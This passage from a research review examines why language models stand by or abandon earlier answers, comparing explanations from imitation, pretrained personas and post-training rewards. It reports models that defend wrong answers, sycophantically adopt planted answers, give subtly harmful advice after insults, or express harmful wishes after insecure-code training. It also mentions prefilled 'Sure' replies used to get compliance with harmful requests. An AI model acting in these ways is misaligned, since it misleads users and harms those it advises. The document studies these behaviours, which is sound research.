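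The two studies differ in their questions, models and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other. Tuning could easily make a model surer of facts while making its opinions depend more on the exact question. Giving different answers to related questions is also not always a fault, since someone can reasonably think euthanasia is morally acceptable and still oppose legalising it.

Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, studied questions with more than one correct answer by asking OpenAI models to continue ambiguous sequences of whole numbers. The sequence 1, 2, 4 can continue with 8 if each number doubles, or with 7 if the steps grow by one. On average, the models were consistent across contexts in 67% to 82% of cases, far more than chance would produce, and more capable models were more consistent. The models mostly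 stayed consistent when the prompt changed the speaker, but they usually also gave substantial probability to other, inconsistent answers.

Bartsch and colleagues conclude that this consistency emerges without specific training for it, but it need not come from pretraining. Kumar and colleagues found that post-training can make a model repeat itself when it rewards only correct answers, so consistency could also be a side effect of training for something else.

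None of these comparisons can show where consistency pressure comes from, because the model never sees an earlier answer. If a model says "Yes" with probability p whenever it meets a question, two separate conversations agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

If tuning raises p from 0.6 to 0.95, agreement rises from 0.52 to 0.905. The formula contains only p, so it gives the same increase whether a visible earlier answer influences the model strongly, weakly or not at all.

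Such results are still a useful baseline for experiments that do show the model an earlier answer. As with Armstrong's couplings, the same shift in log-odds changes the probability much less when the model is already nearly certain. If tuning makes a model surer of its answers, someone who looked only at the probabilities could conclude that post-training had weakened the earlier answer's influence, even though its effect on the log-odds had not changed.

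## Characters learned in pretraining

Rewards can make a model more or less likely to stand by what it has said, but the persona explanation traces the pressure to be consistent to pretraining, when the model learns to write as many different characters. Researchers have good evidence that models represent these characters and that the representations influence assistants after post-training. It is much less clear that assistants acquire a habit of standing by earlier statements this way, because the main experiments on personas did not measure it.

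### Inferring who is writing

A model can predict text better if it infers who wrote it. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe a set of propositions A, a third believe a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, even where they conflict. Each article has a single author and lists ten propositions that the author believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles without labels showing which kind of author wrote each one.

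Of the articles the network generated, 31% fitted an author who believes A, 33% fitted an author who believes B, and 36% fitted only an author who believes both. By the fifth token, the kind of author could be predicted from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy.

The example also shows how much one statement should affect the next. Suppose the two sets are the same size and do not overlap. At the start of an article, a proposition from A has a probability of 0.5. After one proposition from A, the author believes only A with probability 2/3 and believes both sets with probability 1/3, so the next proposition comes from A with probability

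2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.83.

If the next proposition comes from B instead, the author must believe both, and the probability of A returns to 0.5. A single contradiction therefore cancels the effect of the first statement. Andreas measured consistency within a document, but in a tiny network trained only to predict lists, so the result supports imitation as much as it supports personas.

Real authors have lasting features beyond their beliefs. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that a persona need not behave the same way everywhere. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still be the same persona, as long as the person and the situation together predict what they write.

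A model can start writing before settling on a persona. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare this to a game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object before answering questions about it, but a chat model starts answering without having picked one. Each answer rules out some objects, and the next answer has to fit those that remain. If the user asks the model to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers.

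Shanahan and colleagues think a model starts with a range of characters it could speak as and narrows that range as the conversation goes on. The model can therefore be consistent without having committed to anything.

### Selecting the Assistant

Marks and colleagues extend this idea to post-training in their persona selection model. They credit its main parts to earlier work by Andreas, Shanahan and colleagues, and the pseudonymous writer janus, among others. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) had also proposed that language models group writers with shared features into personas and use these personas to predict how a writer will behave in new contexts.

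Marks and colleagues mainly add a way to predict what a model learns from a training example. They ask what sort of character would give that reply to that message, and expect training to make the Assistant more like that character. For example, models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests also start to express a wish to harm people. This does not happen when the user's messages in training ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who writes insecure code unasked may well be malicious, while someone who writes it on request is only following instructions.

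They don't apply this reasoning to consistency pressure, but it is easy to do so. Suppose the Assistant could be either stubborn or candid, with equal probability. Both characters defend a correct answer 95% of the time, but the stubborn one withdraws a wrong answer only 20% of the time and the candid one 90% of the time. A training example in which the Assistant defends a correct answer then provides no evidence about which character it is. An example in which it withdraws a wrong answer raises the probability that it is candid to

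0.90 / (0.90 + 0.20) = 0.82.

The figures are invented, but they suggest that fine-tuning data would affect this trait mainly through replies that deal with a mistake. Tsui found that ordinary fine-tuning datasets contain hardly any corrections, so training on them might leave the Assistant about as stubborn as the people it resembles in pretraining text. But the view that fine-tuning only updates on evidence is probably too simple, and Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict version is too strong.

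### A transcript with two speakers

The persona explanation and a simpler kind of imitation lead to different predictions in the following short transcript. Ruth and Omar are looking at a photograph of an old car. Ruth says it is a 1958 model, and Omar says nothing. A friend then points out that the tail lights look like those of a later model. Someone who had not yet given an opinion would now call the car a 1958 model with probability 0.3.

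If r is the probability of simply repeating Ruth's answer, Kang's formula for repetition gives the probability that the next speaker calls it a 1958 model:

r + (1 − r) × 0.3.

If the pull applies to the text as a whole, r is the same for everyone, say 0.4. If it applies only to the original speaker, r is 0.4 for Ruth and zero for Omar, ignoring any tendency he has to agree with her. If it also depends on character, Ruth's r might be 0.7 if the transcript has described her as stubborn and 0.1 if it has described her as quick to admit mistakes.

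| Next speaker | Pull belongs to the text | Pull belongs to the speaker | Pull also depends on character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, introduced as stubborn | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Ruth, introduced as quick to admit mistakes | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Omar | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Omar's line tests whether the pull toward consistency is tied to the speaker or to the text. Comparing Ruth's two introductions shows whether character also matters. Two earlier results seem to fit the last column. A new system prompt reversed Armstrong's effect in one model, and o4-mini kept supporting a failing division mainly when it played someone with reasons to do so. But neither experiment changed only how stubborn the character was.

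### Trait directions across pretraining

If the Assistant inherits traits from characters in pretraining text, a model should represent those traits before post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* looked for four such traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) in 17 saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The researchers had each version write about a character called Alex, whom the prompt described as having either the trait or its opposite. The difference between the model's average internal states for the two sets of texts gave a direction for the trait. The researchers then added this direction to the model's internal states while it responded to 20 new prompts, and GPT-4.1-mini scored how strongly the responses showed the trait, from 0 to 100.

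Usable directions appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. They may have formed earlier, since the method only works once a model can write coherently. The evil direction reached its full effect almost at once, while the humour trait had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

The directions also worked across different kinds of text. Without steering, the model scored between 1 and 2 for evil. Steering with a direction taken from descriptions of a character raised the score by 11.2 points in other descriptions, 21.5 in dialogue and 6.7 in narration. A representation tied to only one kind of document probably would not transfer like this, so the result suggests that the model represents something about the character.

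Directions taken from early in pretraining still changed the tuned model's behaviour, though post-training altered their effects. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the effect of the impoliteness direction. The effects of the evil and sycophancy directions weakened during the next stage, preference training, and reinforcement learning then made little difference. In Apertus-8B, another open model, directions from pretraining also mostly worked after post-training, and post-training weakened them less overall.

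In Olmo 3, preference training made the model harder to push towards sycophancy, which complicates the idea that such training makes models agreeable. However, the researchers measured the model's response to an artificial push, which may differ from how sycophantic it normally is. They did not look for a direction for standing by earlier statements, or test whether any of the four directions made the model more or less likely to stick to an earlier answer.

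### Traits taken from characters in stories

A tuned assistant can also take on the traits of human characters in the stories it is trained on. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person advises another. In 100 of the stories, the adviser is helpful until the other person insults them, then gives subtly harmful advice. In ordinary conversations on topics that had not appeared in the stories, the fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of those where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. When none of the training stories contained sabotage, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

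The experiment more relevant to consistency pressure tested which characters the assistant imitates. The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6, an open model, on 8,000 stories about two kinds of adviser. In the stories, helpful advisers start talking about bees when someone tells them not to do something, and dismissive advisers start talking about crows. The researchers also trained a version with the animals swapped, in case one was easier to learn. When a user later told the assistant not to do something, it showed the helpful adviser's quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive adviser's in about 10%. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, it showed the dismissive adviser's quirk more often than the helpful one's.

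Each training story appeared entirely within the model's turn, so both helpful and dismissive characters spoke there. The turn markers alone therefore cannot explain why the assistant came to resemble one kind of character more than the other. The model seems to have linked each quirk to a kind of person, then shown that quirk when writing as a similar person. The effect largely reappeared in the base model DeepSeek-V3.1 Base after it trained on the stories and saw a few example dialogues, so it does not depend on earlier post-training. The effect was much weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with text more like ordinary pretraining data.

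The assistant could likewise learn from the teachers, doctors and other advisers in pretraining text to defend its statements, but *Story Imprinting* did not test this. Its most relevant observation is that after an insult, the assistant keeps giving harmful advice for the rest of the conversation. This could be consistency with its previous replies, but the insult also remains in the conversation and could prompt each harmful reply independently. The original Kimi model sometimes did the opposite and dropped its earlier safe advice after an insult, apparently because it treated the insult as a rejection of the advice. That fits agreeableness better than a character who stands by earlier statements.

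The researchers think their results complicate the persona selection model. The stories are about humans, so they give no direct evidence about the Assistant, and talking about bees is unlikely to belong to any character from pretraining. These are good reasons to doubt that training only selects among existing characters. They are weaker objections to a version in which the language model also learns new facts about a kind of person and applies them to the Assistant, because a habit of consistency could then still belong to a character.

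### Pretraining around a chosen persona

Minder and colleagues added a persona of their own design to pretraining. They had a language model write short first-person comments on about 10% of the training documents, judging each one's content by a written set of values. A marker for the assistant preceded each comment. The comments made up only 0.55% of the training text. They trained models of two sizes, the larger with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens.

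Some models were trained on the comments throughout pretraining and others only near its end. All then had the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations. Minder and colleagues tested them on moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments. Each dilemma offered two choices, one of which was sometimes risky, for example because it involved deception. The model trained on the comments throughout did 19 percentage points better at avoiding risky choices than the one trained on them late, and 18 points better than one never trained on them. In the smaller models, with 1.7 billion parameters, these gaps were only about 4 and 2 points.

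The benefit on the dilemmas depended on fine-tuning data written in the style of the same persona. When the fine-tuning data used the original replies from public datasets, the values from pretraining did not carry over to the assistant's choices. Minder and colleagues call the necessary link "persona binding". In another test, they removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article in the set of values. Averaged over five articles, the model that had seen the comments throughout pretraining still cited the missing article 21% as often as it did after full fine-tuning. The model without comments never cited it. At least some of the assistant's behaviour must therefore have come from the persona in pretraining.

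When Minder and colleagues rewrote the comments in the third person, so that they no longer came from a speaker, the smaller model followed the values little better than a model with no comments. This suggests that the model has to learn the values as somebody's, not just see them stated in the text. But this is only one comparison at the smaller scale, and *Story Imprinting* shows that third-person stories can pass on traits in fine-tuning.

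Minder and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, with no preference training or reinforcement learning, so their evidence does not support their general conclusion that post-training cannot install values a model did not learn in pretraining. They also fine-tuned only on conversations with a single reply and measured values with separate multiple-choice questions. The assistant therefore had no earlier answer to defend or withdraw, and the experiments did not measure consistency pressure.

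Researchers could use existing tools to look for consistency pressure. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a language model check each line of a dialogue for clear conflicts with the same speaker's earlier lines, ignoring what anyone else said. This check would show whether a persona contradicts itself, but measuring the pressure would still require changing the earlier lines.

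### Self-contradiction and traits outside the Assistant's turn

Marks and colleagues describe a case in which a model contradicted itself. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, whether 3 + 5 = 8. It concluded in its reasoning that this was correct but began its reply with "No". Within two sentences it apologised and said the equation was true, whereas GPT-4 had defended its false "No" about 9677. Marks and colleagues suspect that Claude predicts both that the Assistant will answer "No" to simple arithmetic questions and that it will be knowledgeable, but fails to combine the two predictions.

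They contrast this with cases where the experimenter begins the model's reply to a harmful request with words such as "Sure, I'm happy to help you." The model then often helps, because that is the most consistent way to continue. The persona selection model can explain this too, but a theory that can explain both keeping and dropping an earlier statement predicts little about consistency pressure unless it specifies when each will happen. Imitation explains the harmful reply just as easily, since people who write "Sure" usually go on to help.

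Another of their experiments suggests that the Assistant's traits can affect text outside its own turn. A user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 two tasks, one it likes and one it dislikes, and says that a coin toss will decide between them. The user's message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue it. In one example, the model gave a probability of 88% to the result that led to the task it liked and 1% to the other. Across 50 versions of the test, it systematically favoured results that led to tasks it liked, while its base model typically gave each result a probability of about one half.

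The model was completing the user's words, so a pull toward consistency that strictly followed the speaker should not have appeared there. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters after post-training. If its tendency to stick to earlier statements also carries over, a post-trained model might show some of this pull when writing other people's lines, and the pull would seem to come from the text rather than the speaker. Base models would then give a clearer test of whether the pull follows the speaker.

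### Influences beyond the persona

The persona selection model may also be incomplete. Marks and colleagues discuss the possibility that post-training creates mechanisms outside any persona, including one that chooses which persona to use. In their example, developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to write as a liar or switch to an honest character whose knowledge ends in 2020. Similarly, a model that keeps defending a wrong answer may be writing as someone who sincerely believes it rather than someone who refuses to take it back.

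Some evidence suggests that post-training adds new representations. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than 1% of the features researchers identified in a tuned model were specific to it, but the new features they describe across studies often concern refusals, false information or the markers that separate the user's turn from the Assistant's. Consistency pressure could easily depend on the last two, so general evidence that tuned models reuse what they learned in pretraining is not enough to establish where this effect comes from.

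Kumar and colleagues' experiment with Gemini also shows that explaining consistency may not require a persona. A model rewarded for a correct second attempt learned to leave its first attempt mostly unchanged. The reward is enough to explain this, although one could also describe the model as having become a more stubborn character.

### Heavier reinforcement learning

Personas may also matter less as developers use more reinforcement learning. In their shorter summary, Marks and colleagues accept that longer and more intensive post-training could make models less persona-like. A forum post, *RL creates split personas*, argues that a heavily trained model learns to adopt whichever persona is most likely to earn a reward in the current context. The model might then keep or change an answer depending on which behavior training rewarded in similar contexts, without a single character producing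 both behaviors. The post's author calls the idea far from proven and offers no new experiments. Another post, *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, accepts that supervised fine-tuning makes some existing characters more likely than others, but questions whether reinforcement learning works the same way.

Marks and colleagues reply that developers greatly increased post-training in 2025, but the persona selection model did not become noticeably less useful. They present this as an impression, not a measurement.

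Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a persona. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning*, this training made a character's lines fit the character's description better than the original Llama model's did, by 58.5% in open conversation, 37.6% in mental health dialogues and 20.6% in teaching. But because the training rewarded this consistency directly, the result is little evidence of how training that rewards only correct answers to mathematics or coding problems affects a persona.

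### Whether personas are more than imitation

A deeper objection is that a persona is itself something a model learns by imitating text, so the two explanations may describe the same process at different levels. In a base model, this is largely right. If different kinds of people write the training text, the best possible prediction of the next line is

P(next line | text) = Σ P(character | text) × P(next line | character, text),

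where the sum runs over all possible characters. An ideal imitator would therefore give stubborn Ruth and candid Ruth different answers, exactly as the persona explanation predicts. The prediction that character matters rules out only a cruder imitator, one that continues the text without working out who is speaking.

The persona explanation also claims that the model makes its predictions by representing characters. The formula describes the output of an ideal predictor, which a real model could approximate without representing characters. The trait directions in Olmo 3 and the quirks that followed similar characters in *Story Imprinting* both suggest that models do represent them. For a base model, then, the persona explanation is best understood as a more specific version of the imitation explanation, with some evidence in its favour.

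The two explanations differ more after post-training. Imitation of human text predicts only how consistent a model will be when it continues text like its training data. The persona selection model also predicts how later training will change that consistency. If training examples show a character who admits mistakes, the Assistant should become more willing to withdraw its answers, even on subjects the examples never mention. Training could also give the Assistant a combination of traits that is rare among human writers, and its consistency might then not match that of any group of people in the pretraining text.

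## Swapping the fine-tuning data, and other tests that would separate the explanations

Fine-tuning two base models on each other's data can show whether a tuned model's habits come from the base model or from the data. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used this method, which they call cross-tuning, to study 32 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement like those that psychologists find in people. Models with the same base model had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data, which suggests that the biases come mainly from pretraining. But none of the tests showed a model its own earlier answer, so they did not measure consistency pressure. A 2026 experiment did plant such answers, and in four of five model families the tuned version adopted them far more often than the base version. The base models may not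 have understood the task, however, so better tests are still needed to find the origin of consistency pressure.

### Stronger biases after tuning

Two years earlier, the same group had found that tuned models were more biased than base models. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, tested three biases. One was the certainty effect, a preference for a sure gain over a gamble that is worth more on average. In their example, the treatment question offers an 80% chance of $4,000 or a certain $3,000, and the control question offers a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000. The $4,000 option is worth more on average both times, but people often abandon it when the alternative is certain. The bias score is

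score = share choosing the target option in treatment questions − share choosing it in control questions.

The target is the $3,000 option. A model that chooses it in 90% of treatment questions and 70% of control questions scores 0.20. The other two biases were the decoy effect, in which a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive, and belief bias, in which people judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

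| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, base | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), tuned | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5, base | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5, tuned | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The researchers compared each tuned model with its base version by subtracting one bias score from the other, a method known as difference-in-differences. Most of the changes were statistically significant, but the change in T5's certainty effect was not.

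The testing method may have produced some of the increase. The base models were scored by the probability of each listed answer, corrected for answers that are likely in any context, while the tuned models were scored by the answers they wrote. In the decoy questions, base GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever it was. Base Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31 when the prompt included unrelated examples of the question format, which was slightly above the tuned version's score without examples. So at least one base model seems to have already had the bias but needed the examples to show it. The other base models' scores stayed low even with examples.

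### Two base models and two datasets

For cross-tuning, Itzhak and colleagues needed two base models with published tuning data and different biases after tuning. They chose OLMo-7B and T5-11B. The Allen Institute for AI had tuned OLMo on Tulu-2, which contains conversations of several turns. Google had tuned T5 on Flan, a collection of more than a thousand language tasks with one instruction and one answer each. The researchers tuned each base model on both collections, after cutting Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match Tulu-2. To save money, they trained a limited set of added weights and left the original weights unchanged.

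They trained 12 models, using three random seeds for each of the four combinations. The seed determines the order of the examples and the starting values of the added weights, so differences between seeds are due to chance. For status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are, OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. Someone who ran only one seed could have reported a bias in either direction. Most biases varied less. Scores averaged over the three seeds correlated with those of the developers' own tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

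The researchers then treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and asked which grouping of the models was tighter. One of their measures is the silhouette score. If a is a model's average distance from the other members of its group and b its average distance from the other group, the score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

averaged over all models. It is close to 1 for well-separated groups and close to 0 when the grouping means nothing. Grouping the models by base model gave 0.104, grouping them by tuning data gave 0.028, and random grouping gave 0.014. An algorithm that looked for two groups without any labels also reached 0.104, and its groups matched the base models almost perfectly when the researchers gave it more detailed scores.

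The base model clearly mattered more than the data, but its score of 0.104 is close to zero. On average, models with different base models were only 12% further apart than models with the same one. The two base models differ in size and architecture as well as pretraining text, so the study shows only an effect of the base model as a whole. Itzhak and colleagues also compared six models that other groups had made from Llama 2 and Mistral, which are more alike than the first two. The scores were 0.096 for base model and 0.014 for data. This is encouraging, but six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so grouping by base model would score highest by chance one time in ten.

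The 2023 result is about how strong the biases are and the 2025 result is about their pattern, so the two are compatible. Before tuning, both OLMo and T5 scored close to zero for belief bias on valid arguments. After their original tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the tuning data were swapped, the direction of the bias mostly stayed with the base model. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which tuning makes visible. They did not measure the latent bias directly, and the same scores could arise if the two architectures learn different things from the same tuning data.

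The same could be true of consistency pressure. Tuning could strengthen it even if the tuning data cont\
ains nothing that teaches a model to stand by its answers, and the same data might strengthen it in one base model and weaken it in another.

### Biases without an earlier answer

Thirty of the 32 biases came from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), which contains 30,000 tests set in business situations. Each test has a control and a treatment version. The model answers them in separate conversations, so it never sees its answer to one when it answers the other.

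Two of the biases come close to consistency pressure. In the test for escalation of commitment, the prompt describes a past decision and attributes it to the model or to someone else. In the test for conservatism, the tendency to revise beliefs too little, the prompt lists three pieces of evidence for option A, followed by the conclusion that A is clearly better. It then lists three pieces of evidence for B, and the model has to state its preference. Malberg and colleagues treat the conclusion as the model's prior belief, but it is only a sentence in the prompt.

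Neither bias was strong in the cross-tuned models. Average scores for escalation were between 0.00 and 0.06, below the 0.088 threshold under which Itzhak and colleagues treat a score as indistinguishable from zero. For conservatism, only OLMo tuned on Flan passed that threshold, averaging 0.15 across three seeds that ranged from 0.05 to 0.25. The finding that biases follow the base model must therefore rest mostly on other biases. The study also used only supervised fine-tuning, so it didn't test the effect of rewarding steadiness or agreeableness.

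Itzhak and colleagues have published their models, however, and anyone could give them an inserted answer. The two datasets suit this test because only examples in Tulu-2 can contain an earlier turn by the assistant. If assistants learn from conversations to stand by earlier answers, both models tuned on Tulu-2 should show more consistency pressure than either model tuned on Flan. If the base model determines the amount of pressure, models with the same base should show similar amounts, whichever dataset they were tuned on.

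### A planted answer before and after tuning

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of five models on multiple-choice questions, with and without a misleading cue. One of the seven cues was a fake earlier turn in which the assistant had chosen a wrong option. The model then had to answer with a single letter.

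The table adds up the counts that Gupta and colleagues published for this cue. It covers only questions that the model answered correctly without the cue and then, with the cue, either answered correctly again or changed to the planted option.

| Model | Base version adopted the planted answer | Tuned version adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% (5 of 637) | 72.9% (1,949 of 2,675) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.5% (3 of 655) | 38.4% (1,166 of 3,036) |
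| Mistral-7B | 3.3% (7 of 215) | 66.6% (1,456 of 2,185) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 8.6% (71 of 821) | 98.7% (2,139 of 2,167) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.7% (2,091 of 2,209) | 27.7% (797 of 2,878) |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that post-training largely creates the susceptibility to such cues. The results in the first four rows seem to strongly support this conclusion and to contradict the view that imitation of text is enough to produce consistency pressure. These results also seem to contradict Armstrong, who found that a single inserted word affected base models about as much as tuned ones.

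Yet the base models may barely have been answering the questions. They received the same prompts as the tuned models, apparently including turn markers they would not have learned to read in pretraining. On one set of questions, which asks for the most likely of four endings to a passage, the table includes 279 cases from base Llama and 1,274 from tuned Gemma. Base Llama's cases were therefore at most 22% of the questions, about what guessing would produce, although its accuracy may have been higher because the table leaves out changes to a third option. A model that always wrote the same letter would be right about a quarter of the time and would look perfectly resistant because it would never adopt a planted answer.

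Results with another cue also suggest that the content of the prompt had little effect on base Llama's answers. Gupta and colleagues gave the models several worked examples with wrong answers, all pointing to the same wrong option. A text predictor should be especially prone to continue such a pattern, but base Llama did so in only 2 of 777 cases.

Qwen2.5 is the exception, and tuning made it much less likely to adopt the planted answer. Its developers say that earlier Qwen chat models helped select its pretraining data and wrote some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may explain its unusual behaviour, though they could not test the idea. If they are right, Qwen2.5 was the only base model able to read the test, because its pretraining data already included text written by chatbots.

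Armstrong also recorded any change in the probability of an answer, often on questions of opinion, while Gupta and colleagues counted only answers that changed from right to wrong. Among the base models, an inserted word affected Mistral-7B more than Qwen2.5-7B in Armstrong's experiment, but Qwen2.5 was by far the more susceptible of the two in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues.

Across the saved versions of OLMo 2, the largest change came with supervised fine-tuning. With all cues counted together, the base model gave way on 5.3% of the questions it knew, and the fine-tuned model gave way on 57.7%. The persona explanation predicts an increase at this stage. But a model also learns to read chat markers and to answer questions reliably at this stage, and either could produce the increase.

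One result from Gupta and colleagues bears on whether tuned models stand by a planted answer just to please the user. For each cue, they computed a direction in the model's internal states that separates cases in which the model gave way to the cue from cases in which it did not. If standing by a planted answer were a way of pleasing the user, its direction should resemble the one for a user who suggests an answer. In Llama, the two directions pointed slightly away from each other, with a cosine of −0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the other four models, the cosine was between 0.12 and 0.40. The two tendencies therefore seem largely separate inside these models.

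### Predictions for five further tests

Five experiments would separate the explanations better. The table gives the result that each explanation predicts if it alone were true.

| Test | Imitation | Persona that keeps its word | Reward for steadiness | Reward for agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same transcripts at every stage of training | Pressure grows during pretraining and changes little later | It appears once the transcript describes a speaker, then jumps for the Assistant at supervised fine-tuning | It rises at preference training | After preference training, it falls if the user objects and rises if the user has built on the claim |
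| Speakers' names swapped in a plain transcript | A speaker's own claim pulls more, by as much as in human transcripts | Only a speaker's own claim pulls | No pull in a base model, and little after tuning because neither speaker is the Assistant | No pull in a base model, and little after tuning because there is no user to please |
| One base model trained on different preferences | Small differences between the resulting models | Differences extend to subjects and traits absent from the training examples | Pressure follows how often the data prefer a kept claim | Pressure follows how often the data prefer agreement |
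| Reward models score kept and revised claims | No preference needed | No preference needed | Kept claims score higher whatever the user thinks | The user's attitude decides which scores higher |
| More authors who change their minds in pretraining | Pressure falls and mostly stays lower after tuning | It falls mainly if those authors resemble the Assistant | Preference training removes the difference | Preference training removes the difference |

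The experiment by Gupta and colleagues is close to the first of these tests, and its problems show how to improve it. A plain-text transcript with a name before each line would be equally familiar to a model at every stage. Before planting answers, the experimenter should check that each version can answer the questions in this format, and use only those that all versions get right with similar confidence. A few examples on unrelated subjects could help the base model, as they did with Mistral, as long as no speaker in them keeps or changes an answer.

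The chat format needs a separate control. The experimenter could briefly fine-tune the base model on chat-formatted conversations that each contain one question and one answer. This would teach the model the chat markers without showing it how an assistant treats its own earlier answers. If consistency pressure rose as much after this training as after the developers' full supervised fine-tuning, the content of the conversations would explain little of the rise.

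Olmo 3 suits this test because its saved versions include some from before the developers added instructions and other assistant-like text. If consistency pressure rose sharply at supervised fine-tuning in the main line of models but did not rise in the line that skips this stage, the example replies used in fine-tuning would be the likely cause.

Even so, the results would not necessarily apply to assistants. Chan and colleagues compare the problem to testing a tumour classifier on how well it guesses patients' sex. If it guesses worse for older patients, that is little evidence that a program trained to guess sex would do the same. Likewise, they argue, an error in a base model need not persist in a model trained to answer questions correctly. A measurement on a base model is therefore a useful starting point for a series, but it can't replace the later measurements.

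### Swapping the names in a transcript

In the earlier example, Ruth dated a car to 1958, and either she or Omar spoke after a friend had questioned the date. A full experiment would use all four combinations of the two names on the first and last lines. The same person speaks both lines in two versions, and different people speak them in the other two. The transcripts are otherwise identical, and comparing the two pairs cancels out anything the model associates with either name.

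Suppose the experiment gave the following results, which are invented. A base model keeps the earlier answer in 70% of cases when the next speaker gave it and in 66% when someone else did. After tuning, the figures are 85% and 60%. The authorship gap has grown from 4 points to 25, and difference-in-differences gives

(85 − 60) − (70 − 66) = 21 points.

Tuning has therefore added 21 points to the effect of authorship. With 500 transcripts for each of the four figures, the 95% margin of error would be about 8 points, so chance in the choice of transcripts would be unlikely to explain the increase. The result would still come from only one training run, and the different seeds in the cross-tuning study show how far two runs on the same data can diverge.

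The result would count against the view that the authorship effect is fully formed by the end of pretraining. But it would not mean that pretraining supplied 4 points and post-training 21, because post-training might amplify something the base model had learned but rarely showed. The result also would not show whether a persona or a reward caused the change. Either could make the model keep more of its own answers, which accounts for 15 of the 21 points. The other 6 come from keeping fewer of other people's answers, which a reward for steadiness does not predict.

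The four figures also leave out how often each model would have given the same answer without any earlier conversation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this rate is 60% for the base model and 75% for the tuned one.

| Model (invented figures) | No earlier answer | Next speaker's own answer | Another speaker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60% | 70% (+10) | 66% (+6) |
| Tuned | 75% | 85% (+10) | 60% (−15) |

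A speaker's own earlier answer now adds 10 points both before and after tuning. The authorship gap grew only because the tuned model started moving away from other people's answers. A reader with only the first four figures would probably have concluded that tuning strengthened the effect of the model's own earlier answer.

Some mechanical effects remain even in a plain transcript. As Chan and colleagues explain, researchers have found a circuit that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to" with "Mary" by suppressing the name that has already appeared twice. If a question offers two names and the first answer repeats one of them, such a circuit could favour the other name and make the model look less consistent. Induction heads would have the opposite effect. Questions that never mention the possible answers would avoid the first problem, and paraphrasing the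 earlier answer would reduce the second.

### Confidence, ceilings and answers chosen by chance

The last table also shows why researchers should report log-odds as well as percentages. A speaker's own answer adds 10 percentage points in both models, but in log-odds the effect grows from 0.44 to 0.64.

Changing the scale doesn't help when a model is already at the limit. In the 2023 study by Itzhak and colleagues, Flan-T5 preferred the more expensive of two products in nearly every control question. A decoy meant to make that product more attractive had almost no room to increase its share, and when a few answers went to the decoy instead, the score fell to −0.18. Similarly, the tuned version of OLMo-2-7B adopts 98.7% of planted answers, so a change in training that made it more consistent would be hard to detect.

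Differences in skill can also hide a bias. The larger of two Flan-T5 models was more likely to accept an invalid argument with a believable conclusion, but it scored lower for belief bias on invalid arguments because it also did worse on the neutral arguments used for comparison. An experiment on consistency pressure could miss the effect in the same way if a base model answers poorly whether or not it is shown an earlier answer.

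Inserted answers also complicate comparisons between models, because the same text may be more probable under one model than another. Post-training often raises the probability a model assigns to the right answer, so a wrong answer inserted in the model's own turn may be less probable after tuning than before. The experimenter could choose answers that both models would have given with similar probability.

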